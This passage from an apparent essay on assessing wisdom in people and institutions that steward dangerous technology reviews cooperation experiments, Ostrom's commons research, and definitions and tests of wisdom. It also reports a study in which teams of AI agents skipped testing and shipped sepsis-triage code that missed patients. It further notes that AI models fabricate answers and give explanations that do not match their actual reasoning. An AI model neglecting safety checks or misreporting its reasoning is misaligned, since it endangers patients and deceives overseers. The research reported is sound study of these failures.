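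This partly answers Thorstad. Under individual choice, 78 per cent of pools failed in the first generation, while under full voting the simulated rate is about 1 per cent per generation. The failure rate fell by a factor of more than 60, although the share of people who cared enough to cooperate rose by less than a third. So the weight people give to a risk can be a poor guide to how much a rule change will reduce it. But Thorstad's point about voters also holds in this game, because a median vote cannot make a group more patient than its median member, and a selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool.

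The game was also much easier than stewardship. The stakes were small, everybody knew exactly how much was safe to take, and nobody outside the vote could take from the pool. When the experimenters reduced the safe total, so that cooperating meant giving up more, each cut of 10 units lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. The experimenters also report that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income and several other factors. That is a correlation, and it concerns a much slower danger than an engineered disease.

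### When nobody can enforce a vote

Sovereign states rarely accept a majority decision that goes against them. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, therefore tested peer punishment, which needs no central authority. They divided 420 students into sequences of four groups of three. Members of the first group received €10 each. If they gave up at least €15 between them, the next group got the same endowment and the same choice. Otherwise, the game ended. In about half the sequences, group members could punish each other after seeing how much each had given up. Each euro a punisher spent cost the target three.

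| Sequences that reached | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| The second group | 29% | 56% |
| The third group | 12% | 28% |
| The fourth group | 0% | 17% |

The share of people who gave at least €5, an equal part of the target, rose from 68 to 79 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. But a small increase matters a lot when everyone has to do their part. If three people each cooperate with a probability of 68 per cent, all three do so 31 per cent of the time, which rises to 49 per cent when the probability is 79 per cent. Both results are close to the observed rates for reaching the second group.

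Punishment was a poor substitute for voting. Five in six sequences still failed before the end, and the cost of punishing cancelled the gain in total earnings. Punishment also can't deter people who don't care about the penalty, such as those in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

Other researchers have tried to change how people think about those who come after them. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, asked some of their 97 subjects to imagine being the next generation and to say what they would want the present one to do. When these subjects then made the real choice from their own position, they took the option that spared later generations in 44.5 per cent of cases, compared with 33.7 per cent for people who had not done the exercise. The evidence is fairly weak. Each person made 36 choices,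 and when the researchers compared people instead of choices, a difference this large had about a 7 per cent chance of arising by luck if the exercise had no effect. Shahen and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which one member of each group acted as a deputy for future people. This helped in a laboratory study with students but made no difference among the general public in Bangladesh, which gives some reason to doubt that a commissioner for future generations would achieve much.

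Self-interest was not enough either. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, told half of their 430 students that they had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the pool they left behind. In a single round, 46 per cent of these students took their fair share or less, compared with 36 per cent of the others. But 85 of the 86 groups took too much. When the students played over five rounds and could watch the total rise, only 8 per cent held back. Having a stake in the future made people greedier when a recording of a busy café was playing. Chang and colleagues suggest that the noise made them feel they were in a crowd, so the pool seemed less likely to last.

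### Dangers that fall on everyone

A technological catastrophe would also hurt the people who caused it, which ought to make cooperation easier. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six, gave each student €40, and gave each group ten rounds to pay a total of €120 into a common fund. If a group missed the target, its members had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all their remaining money. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50, and none when it was 10.

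A fair share of the target was €20. A student who paid nothing into a failing fund could expect to lose €36 when the risk was 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, refusing to pay was therefore profitable and need not show a lack of wisdom. Half of the groups failed at 90 per cent. Those failures are harder to excuse, because everyone would have been better off if the group had succeeded, so self-interest and goodwill both favoured reaching the target.

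Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, showed how much a group's cooperation depends on knowing where the danger lies. Each member of a group of ten could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip bought gave each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups, and in others a computer drew it at random after everyone had paid.

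If everybody else buys their share, a player who leaves out one expensive chip saves 95 cents. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, leaving that chip out raises the chance of disaster by 1/R, at an expected cost of €15/R. Buying it is worthwhile only if R is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would collapse once the range was wider than this.

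| Where the threshold lay | Groups (out of 10) that were sure to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. When it was 140 to 160, no group escaped, although every group would still have been better off buying all 160 chips.

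The last column matters most for measuring wisdom in people. All 500 players were students at the same German university. An assessor who judged their honesty by whether they kept their pledges would have found nearly all players trustworthy in the first version of the game, but fewer than one in five in the last. Most new technologies have danger thresholds far vaguer than a range of 100 to 200 chips. Vague warnings still have some value. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. But where the threshold stays uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade to keep countries cooperating.

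*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a 2020 experiment in which messages between players helped cooperative people persevere when their group was behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

If ordinary people cannot be relied on, society could try to put a few unusually good ones in charge. Self-control and the ability to take other people's perspective may be traits to select for. Baumgartner, Guizar Rosales and Knoch (2023), in *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, scanned the brains of 72 students while they played a similar game, and linked restraint to brain activity associated with both traits. Voters may not choose such people, however. In Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through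 extortion*, players elected representatives to play the collective-risk game for them and tended to choose selfish ones, who paid too little and left fairer representatives to make up most of the shortfall. Electorates that chose selfish representatives benefited as long as other electorates had chosen more generous ones.

### Commons that lasted for centuries

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for rules that had worked outside the laboratory by comparing communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. Some of these communities had lasted for hundreds of years. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced the rule kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to look for offenders.

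Ostrom found that the successful communities tended to share eight features. They had clear limits on who could use the resource and clear boundaries around the resource itself. The rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing them. Monitors answered to the users or were users themselves. Penalties started low and rose with repeated offences. People had cheap ways to settle disputes, and outside governments let them organise themselves. Larger systems had several layers of organisation. Fisheries that lacked most of these features, such as those around Bodrum in Turkey, did badly.

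This is better evidence than a game, because people's livelihoods were at stake and the arrangements lasted for many generations. There is no reason to think that the villagers of Törbel were wiser than the fishers of Bodrum. But Ostrom chose to study only small, renewable resources, each within one country and with between 50 and 15,000 users, who could harm one another but not outsiders.

Some of the features carry over to dangerous technologies better than others. Clear boundaries and monitors who have an incentive to check would suit a licensing system for companies that make DNA to order. Low first penalties are harder to carry over. They work in a village because one extra cow doesn't ruin the pasture, but for a catastrophic technology a regulator would have to apply them to much earlier and smaller violations, such as a missing inspection record. The requirement that users have a say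 is also difficult to apply, because most of the people at risk from an engineered disease don't use the technology.

### The same agent in different organisations

In studies of people, it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the rules and how much from the characters of those involved. This is easier with AI systems, because an experimenter can build a whole team from copies of one model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

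One task was to write a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, programs written by teams missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis than programs written by single agents, a gap of 59 percentage points in the share of cases caught. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and almost zero for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its behaviour on one task was enough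 to predict how safely a team of its copies would act on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then used another AI model to search the agents' records for an explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

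Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having the agents review each other's work. Telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility did not close the gap on the sepsis task. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with the authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent or better. On the news task, it came close to doing so for every model except one.

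The study covers only Anthropic's models, and it assumes the single agent's choice was right, although a program that treats more patients also costs more. Copies of an AI model also lack some of the motives of a human team, such as ambition or fear of the boss. But the team and the single agent ran on the same model, so a difference in underlying character cannot explain any difference between them. An assessor who had tested that model on its own would have passed it, and the team would still have missed most of the additional patients that the single agent caught.

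### How good people must be under each rule

The pool game shows how much the minimum required of people can change when the rules change. The table gives the share of people who must be cooperators for one generation to have a 95 per cent chance of passing the pool on, under the same simple assumptions as before. The larger group has a proportionally larger pool.

| Rule | Group of 5 | Group of 101 |
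|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides alone | 99% | 99.95% |
| A vote binds all but two people | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| A vote binds everyone | 81% | 58% |

As the group grows, the share of people who must be cooperators rises towards 100 per cent if anyone can act alone, as it did in the calculation of how many people could end civilisation. If a vote binds everyone, the required share falls towards a bare majority. A group of 101 people, 70 per cent of them cooperators, would almost certainly pass with a binding vote and almost certainly fail if each could act alone. The minimum level of wisdom therefore depends on the rules as well as the people.

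Rules are not enough on their own either. If only 40 per cent of the 101 were cooperators, a binding vote would preserve the pool about 2 per cent of the time. People also have to write the rules, accept them when they lose the vote and pay for enforcement. No world body can yet hold a vote that binds every state. In practice, no vote can bind a single person who can act unseen with materials that anyone can buy, so the first row of the table applies in that case.

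An assessor should therefore test people within the arrangements where they will make decisions, and report results for both the people and the arrangements. For an AI company, that would include finding out who has the authority to stop a launch, and whether other staff have stopped checking because they assume that person is doing it.

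## Defining wisdom by things that can be observed

An assessor can't know what to look for in a company or a government until wisdom has a definition that a stranger could apply.

A useful definition of wisdom should describe how a steward works, so that evidence can show whether working that way reduces risk. Judging stewards wise because no catastrophe happened while they were in charge would be unreliable. A steward with a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe each year gets through a decade about 90 per cent of the time, so most stewards this reckless would pass. Defining wisdom as whatever keeps the risk low would be circular. An assessor would have to know the risk in order to measure the wisdom, and the claim that wisdom makes people safer would be true by definition.

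Wisdom also has to differ from intelligence, knowledge or good values alone, because otherwise an intelligence test, an exam or a questionnaire about values would be enough to measure it. People can cause harm despite good intentions or knowledge. For example, Thomas Austin meant no harm when he released his rabbits, and the fishing fleets in Tegmark's example may know exactly what they are doing to the fish stock.

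### What philosophers mean by wisdom

Humility is one of the oldest candidates. In Plato's *Apology*, an oracle declares that nobody is wiser than Socrates. He questions politicians, poets and craftsmen, and finds that they all think they know more than they do. On one reading, people are wise to the extent that they believe they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) rejects this theory because many people correctly believe that they are not wise. A safety board could sincerely admit that it does not know whether a machine is safe and still switch it on. But the *Analects* of Confucius and the *Daodejing* also link wisdom to knowing one's own ignorance, so there is good reason to include humility as one part of the definition.

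Most of the philosophers in the entry agree that wise people know how to live well. Stephen Grimm divides this into knowing what matters for well-being, where one stands in relation to it, and a strategy for achieving it. A steward would similarly need to know what the technology puts at stake, how close the danger is and what to do about it. Robert Nozick's longer list includes concerns familiar to safety regulators, such as which dangers threaten one's goals, how to reduce them and when to take a long-term view.

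Grimm and Cheng-hung Tsai also hold that a wise person succeeds in living well. For stewards, this would bring the circularity back, because a steward who did everything right could still be unlucky. Dennis Whitcomb objects with the example of a deeply depressed man who knows how to live well but wants only to stay in his room. Whitcomb would take this man's advice and think him wise. The man might make a good adviser, but he would be useless as a steward. Sharon Ryan and Shane Ryan hold the middle position that wise people are committed or disposed to living well, whether or not they manage it. That suits stewardship best, since an assessor can look for commitment in what a steward spends and gives up, without waiting to see how things turn out.

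Jason Swartwood compares wisdom to a firefighter's expertise, which is an attractive comparison because observers can watch a skill being used. However, firefighters learn from many fires, and Matt Stichter discusses the worry that people trying to act morally seldom find out whether they got it right. People responsible for a technology that could cause a catastrophe have the same difficulty learning whether their decisions about preventing one were right.

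The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell wants universities to pursue wisdom instead of concentrating on knowledge. With Ronald Barnett he defines wisdom as "the capacity to realize what is of value in life, for oneself and others", which includes technical know-how. "Realize" can mean noticing something or bringing it about, and a steward has to do both. Cottey (2011), in *The wisdom of sages*, uses this definition to criticise the teaching of nuclear physics. He had examined 57 degree-level textbooks and found that they almost entirely avoided nuclear weapons, so a student could master one and learn next to nothing about the subject's most dangerous use. This is a clear case of knowledge without wisdom, but Maxwell's definition is too broad for an assessor to know what to check.

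### What psychologists look for

Psychologists have had to be more specific, because they wanted to study wisdom in experiments. In the Berlin model, which Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, describe, wisdom is expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. It has five criteria:

- factual knowledge about life and human nature
- knowledge of how to handle life's problems, for instance how to give advice or weigh goals
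- awareness of the different settings of a life and how they change over time
- tolerance of other people's values, within limits set by concern for the common good
- recognising and managing uncertainty

Trained judges apply the five criteria to what people say as they think aloud about a problem, such as that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. An answer counts as wise only if it scores highly on all five.

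Baltes and Staudinger also report evidence that wisdom in this sense differs from intelligence. In one study, researchers tried to predict people's wisdom scores from 33 other measures. Intelligence by itself accounted for 2 per cent of the variation, as did personality, while thinking style and creativity accounted for 15 per cent. A second wisdom task explained 19 per cent that none of the 33 measures had captured. An intelligence test would therefore be a poor substitute for a wisdom test, although the 2 per cent leaves out whatever intelligence shares with the other measures, and some of the 19 per cent may reflect the common format of the two wisdom tasks.

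The tasks concern private life, and someone who gives excellent advice about marrying young may know nothing about reactors. But Baltes and Staudinger regard wisdom as a collective product that any individual has only to a limited degree, and they think the five criteria could be applied even to state constitutions.

Robert Sternberg's *Balance Theory of Wisdom* gives more attention to conflicts of interest. It defines wisdom as using one's abilities and knowledge, guided by positive ethical values, to achieve a common good. This involves balancing one's own interests, other people's and those of the wider community, over the short and long term. The interests need not have equal weight. Sternberg also lists the ways clever leaders fail. They are unrealistically optimistic or self-centred, they believe they know everything, can do anything and cannot be hurt, or they stop thinking about ethics.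 An assessor may find this list easier to use than the definition, because such faults tend to show up in memos and plans.

After wisdom researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to settle their differences, Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) set out a common model in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, with the help of a survey of people in the field. The model defines wisdom as the morally grounded use of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, their reply to commentators, names its two components as moral aspirations and "perspectival" metacognition, which includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge and considering other points of view. Wisdom in this model needs both, because a person could mean well without this kind of thinking, or use it to plan skilfully for a terrible cause.

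Agreement among researchers shows how they use the word, but not that these qualities prevent disasters. Swartwood goes further and argues that wisdom is an ideal of how people ought to decide, so empirical research cannot define it without help from ethics.

### Strategies for problems that nobody can calculate

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of what metacognition is for. On this account, people need wisdom for intractable problems, which techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. They would not need it if every problem had a correct answer and they could always get the information to find it. The kinds of problem in the table come from the paper, but the examples do not.

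| Kind of problem | Why calculation fails | Example from stewardship |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake have no common scale | Surveillance that prevents attacks but reduces freedom |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what people want | A drug that alters people's motives |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | A discovery in a wholly new field |
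| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start have large effects | A false alarm during a nuclear crisis |
| Non-stationary | The underlying process keeps changing | A weapon that gets cheaper every year |
| Out of distribution | The situation is far beyond experience | The first test of an atomic bomb |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer takes impossible resources | Checking everything a complex program could do |

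To decide what to do about such problems, people use what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies. These include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal tools such as risk calculations. People have many of these strategies, and they conflict, as do the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost." Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by helping people seek the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result is plausible.

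One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who recognises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms, so she asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She considers whether something unusual about this patient makes the colleague's expertise less relevant, and then takes his advice. An observer could follow each step or find it in the notes, and none of the steps depends on the patient's recovery, so a definition based on such steps can avoid circularity.

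On this account, a risk calculation is one of a wise steward's tools. A team that has calculated a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe needs metacognition to decide how far to trust its own analysis.

Johnson and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They describe systems that often invented an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and that judged their own abilities and the strength of their evidence poorly. They expect better metacognition to make AI more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer. One strategy they suggest is a bias towards inaction, under which an AI system would avoid any action that risked harm according to even one of several conflicting human norms. Taken literally, this would rule out almost everything, since most actions violate somebody's norms. The strategy therefore needs metacognition to regulate it, and they say the system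 would have to learn what the conflicting views are and avoid overconfidence.

They also think developers may need to teach AI wise ways of reasoning as well as, or perhaps instead of, giving it the right values. People disagree about values, and today's values may be mistaken. Governments and markets already help people with conflicting interests live together, and Johnson and colleagues would like AI to work within such institutions.

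The hard part is telling wisdom from a good imitation. Developers usually train an AI system by rewarding its outputs, and a human judge may like an output for the wrong reasons. A system trained this way could copy a wise person's decisions without reasoning wisely. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking the system for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding only the right combination. But they also cite evidence that AI models' explanations do not always match how the models reached their answers, so this training might only teach a system to describe a good strategy. Companies and governments can also publish admirable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

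Johnson and colleagues accept that wisdom involves more than metacognition, since most models also include concern for the common good. They suggest that such concern may often be the best policy even for selfish people, for instance when they deal with the same partners repeatedly or care about their reputation. These incentives give little reassurance about an existential catastrophe, because there may be no survivors to retaliate or to think worse of whoever caused it. A terrorist could also have good metacognition, recognising what he doesn't know, consulting experts and checking his results. A definition for stewards therefore has to state the moral aim separately, as the common model does.

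### Five functions of a wise steward

None of these accounts was written for people who manage dangerous technology. The five functions in the table are a new synthesis of the accounts and the cases and experiments in earlier sections. Nobody has tested whether stewards who perform these functions have fewer disasters.

| Function | An observable sign | A way to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing harm | Before a launch, the steward records specific ways it could go wrong, with dates and probabilities | List so many vague dangers that one of them is bound to happen |
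| Weighing everyone affected | An objection from people who bear the risk without sharing the gains has changed a decision | Consult people who are likely to agree, or consult after deciding |
| Holding back when warranted | The steward names a condition for stopping in advance, and stops at real cost when it is met | Set a condition that nothing will meet, or "pause" work that was already late |
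| Acting together | The steward accepts inspection and keeps to a joint decision that it voted against | Sign pledges that nobody can enforce |
| Noticing and correcting error | The steward finds and reports its own faults before outsiders do, and fixes them quickly | Avoid looking for faults, or confess only trivial ones |

Foreseeing harm depends more than the others on intelligence and knowledge. It also takes a willingness to imagine failure. In another of Johnson and colleagues' examples, a political consultant supposes that his client has lost the election and asks why. Faked foresight is easier to spot when predictions include dates and probabilities, because an assessor can later count how many of the listed dangers occurred and how many real harms were missing from the list.

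The criterion of weighing everyone affected comes from Sternberg's balance of interests. Its observable sign is a changed decision, because it is easy to consult people without considering their views. A steward need not give in to every objection, but one that has consulted people fifty times and never changed a decision probably isn't listening.

The third function comes from Tristan Harris's emphasis on restraint, but restraint can also do harm. A government that never let anyone learn to deflect asteroids would eventually suffer an impact it could have prevented. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers have begun to study when features of wisdom do harm. In a reactor emergency, for instance, there isn't time to gather every point of view. An assessor should therefore also check whether the steward went ahead when the condition for stopping was not met, because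 a steward that always refuses hasn't shown that it can judge when to refuse.

Keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a steward is willing to act together with others. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players kept their pledges far less often when they were unsure where the danger lay. Complying after losing a vote is better evidence. People can also cooperate to do harm, as when companies fix prices, so this function is worth little without the second function.

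A steward that reports more faults may be making more mistakes or looking harder for them. One way to find out is to plant a known fault and see whether anyone notices. The AI teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied showed diffusion of responsibility, and might well have failed such a test.

The list isn't circular, because all five signs can appear before any catastrophe, and a steward could show every one of them and still suffer a catastrophe through bad luck. The list also describes something different from intelligence, knowledge or good values. A brilliant company may foresee harm well but refuse all inspection, and a kind company that listens to everybody may still miss its own mistakes. The sense-making that the Center for Humane Technology emphasises would help mostly with the first and last functions.

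An assessor should score the functions separately. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues observe in *Wisdom Reconsidered* that theories of wisdom often assume its features reflect a single trait and appear consistently across situations, and that these assumptions remain largely untested. A company that promptly corrects faults in its software may ignore faults in its security. One person doesn't have to perform all the functions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some researchers now ask whether wisdom belongs to a social system instead of to individuals. An institution could divide the functions among a pessimistic forecaster, a stubborn inspector and a diplomat, even if none of them would be considered wise alone.

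### Would other cultures accept the list?

People in different societies might reasonably complain that the list reflects the tastes of Western academics. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) expected to find large cultural differences. They had roughly 2,700 people compare ten characters, including a scientist, a politician, a religious person, a 12-year-old and themselves. For each pair, participants said which was more likely to do each of 19 things when facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. The participants then rated each character's wisdom.

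The answers fell along the same two dimensions in all eight cultural regions. The first, reflective orientation, covers thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling emotions and learning from experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, covers caring about others' feelings, considering their perspectives and recognising that one might be wrong. Reflective orientation correlated more strongly with ratings of wisdom (0.47) than socio-emotional awareness did (0.23). Only characters who seemed high on both received the highest ratings. Among characters who seemed equally unreflective, the more caring ones were rated less wise.

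People in different regions agreed almost perfectly about which characters were more reflective (an average correlation of 0.97), but less about which were more socially and emotionally aware (0.81). This suggests that assessors from different countries would agree more easily about how well a steward foresees harm than about how well it weighs everyone affected, so the latter should be judged by assessors from several places. Rudnev and colleagues also found that people rated themselves above most of the other characters on socio-emotional awareness but below most of them on reflection. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a steward's own account of how considerate it is.

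The study answers only part of the objection. The researchers took most of the 19 items from existing models of wisdom, including the common model, so people in Morocco or South Africa had no chance to propose a quality that was missing. The study used convenience samples, and in four countries all the participants were university students. It also measured who seems wise, and people across the world could agree about that and still be wrong about who handles danger well.

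A better defence of the list is that it describes what stewardship requires. Societies with very different ideas of a good life still have reason to want the people running a dangerous laboratory to notice a leak.

### Does the list smuggle in politics?

Someone who favours rapid innovation might object that treating restraint and collective action as wisdom favours one side's policies. Sternberg concedes that "common good" has no obvious or agreed definition, and thinks a large part of wisdom is finding one and persuading others to accept it. An assessor who gave stewards high marks for pursuing the common good could easily be rewarding them for sharing the assessor's politics.

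Stewardship has a narrower aim than the common good, and people of nearly every political view share that aim, although they disagree about what to sacrifice for it. The signs also concern how a steward makes decisions and whether it keeps to them, so a government that chose rapid development could score as well as one that chose a ban, provided it had listened to those at risk, set a condition for stopping and accepted inspection.

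The definition still involves a political judgement. "Everyone affected" includes foreigners and people not yet born, so a government that gave them no weight would fail the second function. Analysing the word "wisdom" cannot remove this judgement, because philosophers disagree about whether a wise person must be good. Aristotle held that nobody can be practically wise without being good, while Whitcomb thinks that a deeply evil person could be wise. The case for including the judgement is practical, because a steward who is indifferent to the deaths of foreigners is a danger to them, however shrewd the steward is.

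An assessor can at least state this value openly and check for others that went unnoticed. For example, the assessor could give raters from opposing parties the same decision records with the steward's name removed. If their scores for a function depended on which party they supported, the assessor would need to rewrite the sign or drop it.

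## Measuring the wisdom of individuals and of AI advisers

Psychologists published the first formal test of wisdom in 1990. Since then there have been almost as many definitions of wisdom as research teams, and each definition has its own measure, according to *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023). Someone assessing a laboratory director could choose from many tests, but nearly all of them concern private life. Researchers have tested AI advisers for wisdom much less, though they have tested them heavily on forecasting, which is one part of it.

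### Reliability, validity and comparison groups

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. For questionnaires, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, a number that approaches 1 when people who score highly on some items also score highly on the rest. When judges mark spoken answers, researchers check how closely the judges agree. Researchers can also give the same people the test twice. Monika Ardelt, who designed one of the best-known wisdom questionnaires, found a correlation of 0.85 between people's scores ten months apart.

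A reliable test gives consistent scores, but it also needs validity, which means that it measures what it claims to measure. Researchers check whether its scores agree with other measures of the same quality, and whether people who ought to have more of that quality score higher. For stewardship, the most important check is whether high scorers go on to make better decisions.

*How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) compared four wisdom tests on the same people. Glück and colleagues asked for nominations of particularly wise people through newspapers and radio in the Austrian province of Carinthia, then tested 47 nominees and 123 other residents. The nominees scored higher on all four tests. But 38 per cent of them had a university degree, compared with 13 per cent of the others. When the researchers adjusted for education and vocabulary, the difference on the only test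 that made people reason aloud just missed statistical significance. Without a well-matched comparison group, an assessor could mistake schooling for wisdom. Nomination is also a rough standard, because some nominators knew their nominee much better than others did.

### Asking people about themselves

Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39 items on understanding life, seeing things from several sides, and compassion. Many describe an unwise attitude, such as "It is better not to know too much about things that cannot be changed", and people score points by disagreeing. Webster's Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale has 40 items on hard experiences, emotions, memories, humour and openness. The San Diego Wisdom Scale has 24 items on six topics, including insight, tolerance of other people's values and decisiveness.

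Some of these items would mislead someone assessing stewards. Webster's scale gives credit for having overcome painful events, so a director who has had an easy life would score lower. The San Diego scale gives lower scores to people who find decisions difficult, but deciding whether to release a new organism probably should be difficult. Its parts also vary in reliability. *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)*, a trial of a mental health programme for phones, reported an alpha of 0.80 for the whole scale but only 0.45 for the items on treating others well, which come closest to measuring whether someone considers everyone affected by a decision.

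Asking people about themselves works less well for wisdom than for a trait like shyness. Shy people usually know that they are shy, but wisdom includes knowing one's own limits, so wise people may rate themselves too low and foolish people too high. Glück and colleagues cite a study in which scores on Webster's wisdom scale correlated 0.26 with self-deception. Scores on Ardelt's scale correlated 0.20 with self-deception and 0.24 with trying to make a good impression, although Ardelt had found no such link. Asking people to disagree with unwise statements does not fully solve the problem. Someone may reject the statement that things often go wrong through no fault of their own because they think nothing ever goes wrong for them.

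These correlations are fairly small, but they come from volunteers who had nothing to gain from a high score. A candidate for a powerful job would have a strong reason to exaggerate and could easily guess which answers score well.

### Marking what people say

The Berlin task, the main alternative, records people thinking aloud about a problem. Glück and colleagues asked what a person could consider and do if they looked back on their life and realised that they had not achieved what they once hoped to. Ten trained students, two for each of the five Berlin criteria, rated the transcripts from 1 (very little like an ideal answer) to 7 (very much like one). For example, a speaker could score well on managing uncertainty by admitting that it is hard to give good advice even to people one knows well.

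The judges agreed fairly well about practical knowledge (a correlation of 0.72) but much less about whether a speaker had considered how the problem depends on a person's age and circumstances (0.47). The total of all ten marks was more reliable (an alpha of 0.85). Marking is slow and expensive, but Dong and colleagues report that untrained judges who give a single overall mark agree moderately to strongly with trained ones.

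People taking the Berlin task don't know the criteria, or even that it is a test of wisdom, so it is harder to fake than a questionnaire. It also produces much lower scores. In *Looking Beyond Linear*, people averaged 4.85 out of 7 on Ardelt's questionnaire and 2.33 out of 7 on the Berlin task. The two scores may not be directly comparable, but we would expect such a gap if people overrate their own wisdom.

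Ardelt objects that an intelligent person may give excellent advice about a fictional problem and act much less wisely when the problem is their own. Dong and colleagues make a related distinction between maximal performance, the best a person can do, and typical performance, what they usually do. An interview mostly shows maximal performance, but the safety of a laboratory may depend on what its director does when tired, busy and unobserved.

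Another performance test, by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues, is closer to public decisions. People read a newspaper article about a conflict in society and say how they think it will develop and why. Judges look for signs of wisdom, such as considering both sides' perspectives and admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Researchers could easily replace the article with one about a dispute over a new technology, but they would need to check the new version's reliability and validity separately.

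### How little the tests agree

The table gives results from Glück and colleagues' study. The study also included the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory, a questionnaire about inner peace and feeling connected to others. The last column uses the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| Test | Reliability (alpha) | Correlation with the Berlin task | Nominees' lead over the others, in standard deviations |
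|---|---|---|---|
| Ardelt's scale | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Webster's scale | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| Self-Transcendence Inventory | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| Berlin task | 0.85 | – | 0.5 |

Each test is fairly consistent internally, but the questionnaires correlate only weakly with the Berlin task. Even two questionnaires, Ardelt's and Webster's scales, have a correlation of only 0.26. Random error in the scores cannot explain these weak correlations. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates what it would be without random error. For Ardelt's scale and the Berlin task, this raises the correlation from 0.25 to only 0.29 (0.25 ÷ √(0.86 × 0.85)).

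Suppose an assessor chose the top tenth of candidates on one of two wisdom tests whose scores have a correlation of 0.25. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about 19 per cent of those chosen would also be in the top tenth on the other test, compared with 10 per cent if the two were unrelated. The choice of test would therefore largely determine who was judged wise.

The tests seem to measure different qualities. Scores on Webster's scale had a correlation of 0.39 with empathy, while scores on the Berlin task did not correlate with it. Glück and colleagues looked for a common factor behind all the tests and found three clusters of scores that were only weakly related. This is another reason to score the functions of a wise steward separately, since a single total would depend on which test contributed most.

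### The same person in another situation

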